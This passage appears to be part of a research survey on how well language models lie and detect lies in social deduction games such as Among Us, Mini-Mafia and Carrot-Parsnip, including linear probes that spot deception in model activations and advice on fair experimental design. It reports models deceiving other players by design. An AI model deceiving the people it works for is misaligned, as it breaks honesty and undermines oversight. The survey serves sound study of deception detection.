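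Deception can also be detected from the liar's internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. Probes trained on examples from outside the game ranked a deceptive move above an honest one about 99% of the time, and the figure for outright lies was 94%. WOLF's listeners scored below 60% on a comparable measure, so the activations contained information that may not have been in the conversation. The probes may have had an easier task, though, because deception and being an impostor almost always go together in these games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might partly be responding to words associated with that role.

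### Whether good liars are good detectors

Four sets of games allow a comparison across models. The Mini-Mafia correlation comes from the win rates above. The last column gives a rough 95% range.

| Game | Models | What the correlation compares | Correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us in Minecraft | 12 | Wins as impostor and as crewmate | 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.91 |
| Mini-Mafia | 10 | Wins as mafioso and as villager | 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.90 |
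| Carrot-Parsnip | 5 | Wins as the deceiver and as the group | 0.20 | −0.83 to 0.92 |
| Among Us with measured beliefs | 21 | Detection as crewmate and survival as impostor | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |

In Carrot-Parsnip, one player is secretly the Parsnip, the other four are Carrots, and players have only what the others say to go on. The Carrots win if at least three players vote for the Parsnip after three rounds of discussion. In a tournament of five inexpensive models, Grok 4.1 Fast was far better than the others at detecting but ordinary at deceiving. It won 39 of 50 games as the Carrots, while the others won between 11 and 16. As the Parsnip it won 32 of 50, and the others won between 25 and 38. (The published table seems to have its column headings swapped, so these figures follow the only reading that fits the accompanying discussion.)

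Grok might have been voting out whichever player wrote differently from itself. A follow-up tested this by putting four copies of Grok in a game with one Claude Haiku 3 and telling the players that there might be no Parsnip. The Grok copies eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the Parsnip and in 5 of 50 when it was innocent, so they were clearly responding to more than its style. But when the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the Parsnip against Grok, Sonnet won all ten games.

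The Carrot-Parsnip result covers only five models, too few to contradict the positive correlations in the first two rows. It does show that a model can be much better at one skill than the other. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite imbalance in Mini-Mafia. Olson and colleagues report that models that accused more accurately in LieCraft were also better defectors, but they give no correlation coefficient.

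A simpler explanation for the negative correlation than a conflict between the skills is that one model played every seat in each game. If a model was good at detecting lies, its impostors faced good detectors, so they would survive less often even if they lied no worse than other models' impostors.

The most likely explanation is that general ability improves both skills, so they usually rise together, though an individual model can still be better at one than the other. General ability might also raise win rates without improving either skill, as the Minecraft games suggested. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, which ran 90,720 games of a four-player word game across nine models, found a correlation of 0.61 between detection accuracy and results, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The number of games hardly matters because the comparison is between models, and there were few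 of them.

### Whether models lie better than they detect

Several of these authors go further and conclude that models are better at lying than at detecting lies, or are improving faster at lying. In *The Traitors*, Curvo ran a hidden-traitor game ten times each with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o deceived best but was also unusually easy to fool, which Curvo takes as a hint that deception may scale faster than detection. Agarwal and colleagues made the same idea the guiding hypothesis of *WOLF*, but they could not test it because they did not compare models.

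Ten runs per model are too few to establish a trend. If each run used one model for every seat, as the description suggests, the two findings about GPT-4o could also reflect a single effect, because better liars make the other players look more gullible.

Detecting lies is harder than telling them. A liar needs one plausible story and usually knows which facts it has to fit, while a detector starts with weak evidence and has to compare several players' stories, most of which are true. Even an ideal detector can only guess against liars who imitate honest players perfectly, so a low detection rate doesn't by itself show poor reasoning.

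Raw percentages also have different baselines. In 250 games of Carrot-Parsnip between copies of GPT-4o-mini, the Parsnip survived 75% of the time, but it would have survived 80% of the time if the group had always eliminated someone at random. The detectors therefore did slightly better than chance, and the Parsnip did slightly worse than a liar who gave nothing away.

A model's deception rating can't be compared directly with its detection rating, because each has its own scale. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso started every model at 1500 for both Deception Elo and Detection Elo, but that number is arbitrary, so a model with equal ratings isn't necessarily equally good at both. In the Mini-Mafia formula, doubling every m and d while halving every v leaves all the predictions unchanged, so it makes no sense to ask whether a model's m is bigger than its v.

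The Mini-Mafia results can be used to compare how much a better model helps the liar and the detector, because the same five models filled the other seats in both cases. The three small open models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) won an average of 22% of their games as the mafioso and 56% as the villager, while the other seven won 33% and 66%. Moving to a larger model therefore added about 11 points for the liar and 9 for the detector, or factors of about 1.7 and 1.5 in odds. The difference between these gains is too small to be meaningful, since villager win rates among the seven ranged from 54% to 84%.

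In that game at least, deception did not clearly scale faster than detection. The mafia won only 35% of all games, but they faced a witness who knew the truth. Crewmates in Among Us often have no such witness.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would have each model play both roles against the same set of opponents, as Mini-Mafia does, and never only against itself. It would use the same measure for both skills, such as how much the listeners' suspicion of the true deceiver changes. One could then replace only the liar or only the listeners and compare the effects. Both replacements would have to involve the same number of players, since replacing five crewmates does more than replacing one impostor.

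Detectors should also be tested on the same evidence, because some discussions are harder to judge than others. It would help to give several detectors identical transcripts and compare their judgments with the best estimate that anyone could make from each transcript. LieCraft let an agent's choice of role determine how often it appeared in the results, which should be avoided.

Small details of the game setup can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso won 41% of games when it spoke last, compared with 35% overall, and detectives gained 7 points from speaking last. Players called Bob won 2 points more often than players called Diana. A fair test would rotate speaking order and names, and repeat the games with several differently worded prompts.

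It would also include people. Kao and colleagues compared human and machine liars, but in separate games with very different kinds of conversation. In slides for a late-2025 conference, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso listed human players among their future plans.

No published study appears to give separate lying and detecting scores for the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in Mirakhor's comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, covers other 2026 models and appears to list win rates for each side, but win rates have all the problems described above. The good side won 931 of the leaderboard's 1,560 games.

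More recent models have only detection scores. Saad and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as investigators but not as evil players, and the Werewolf study of accusations tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 only as listeners.
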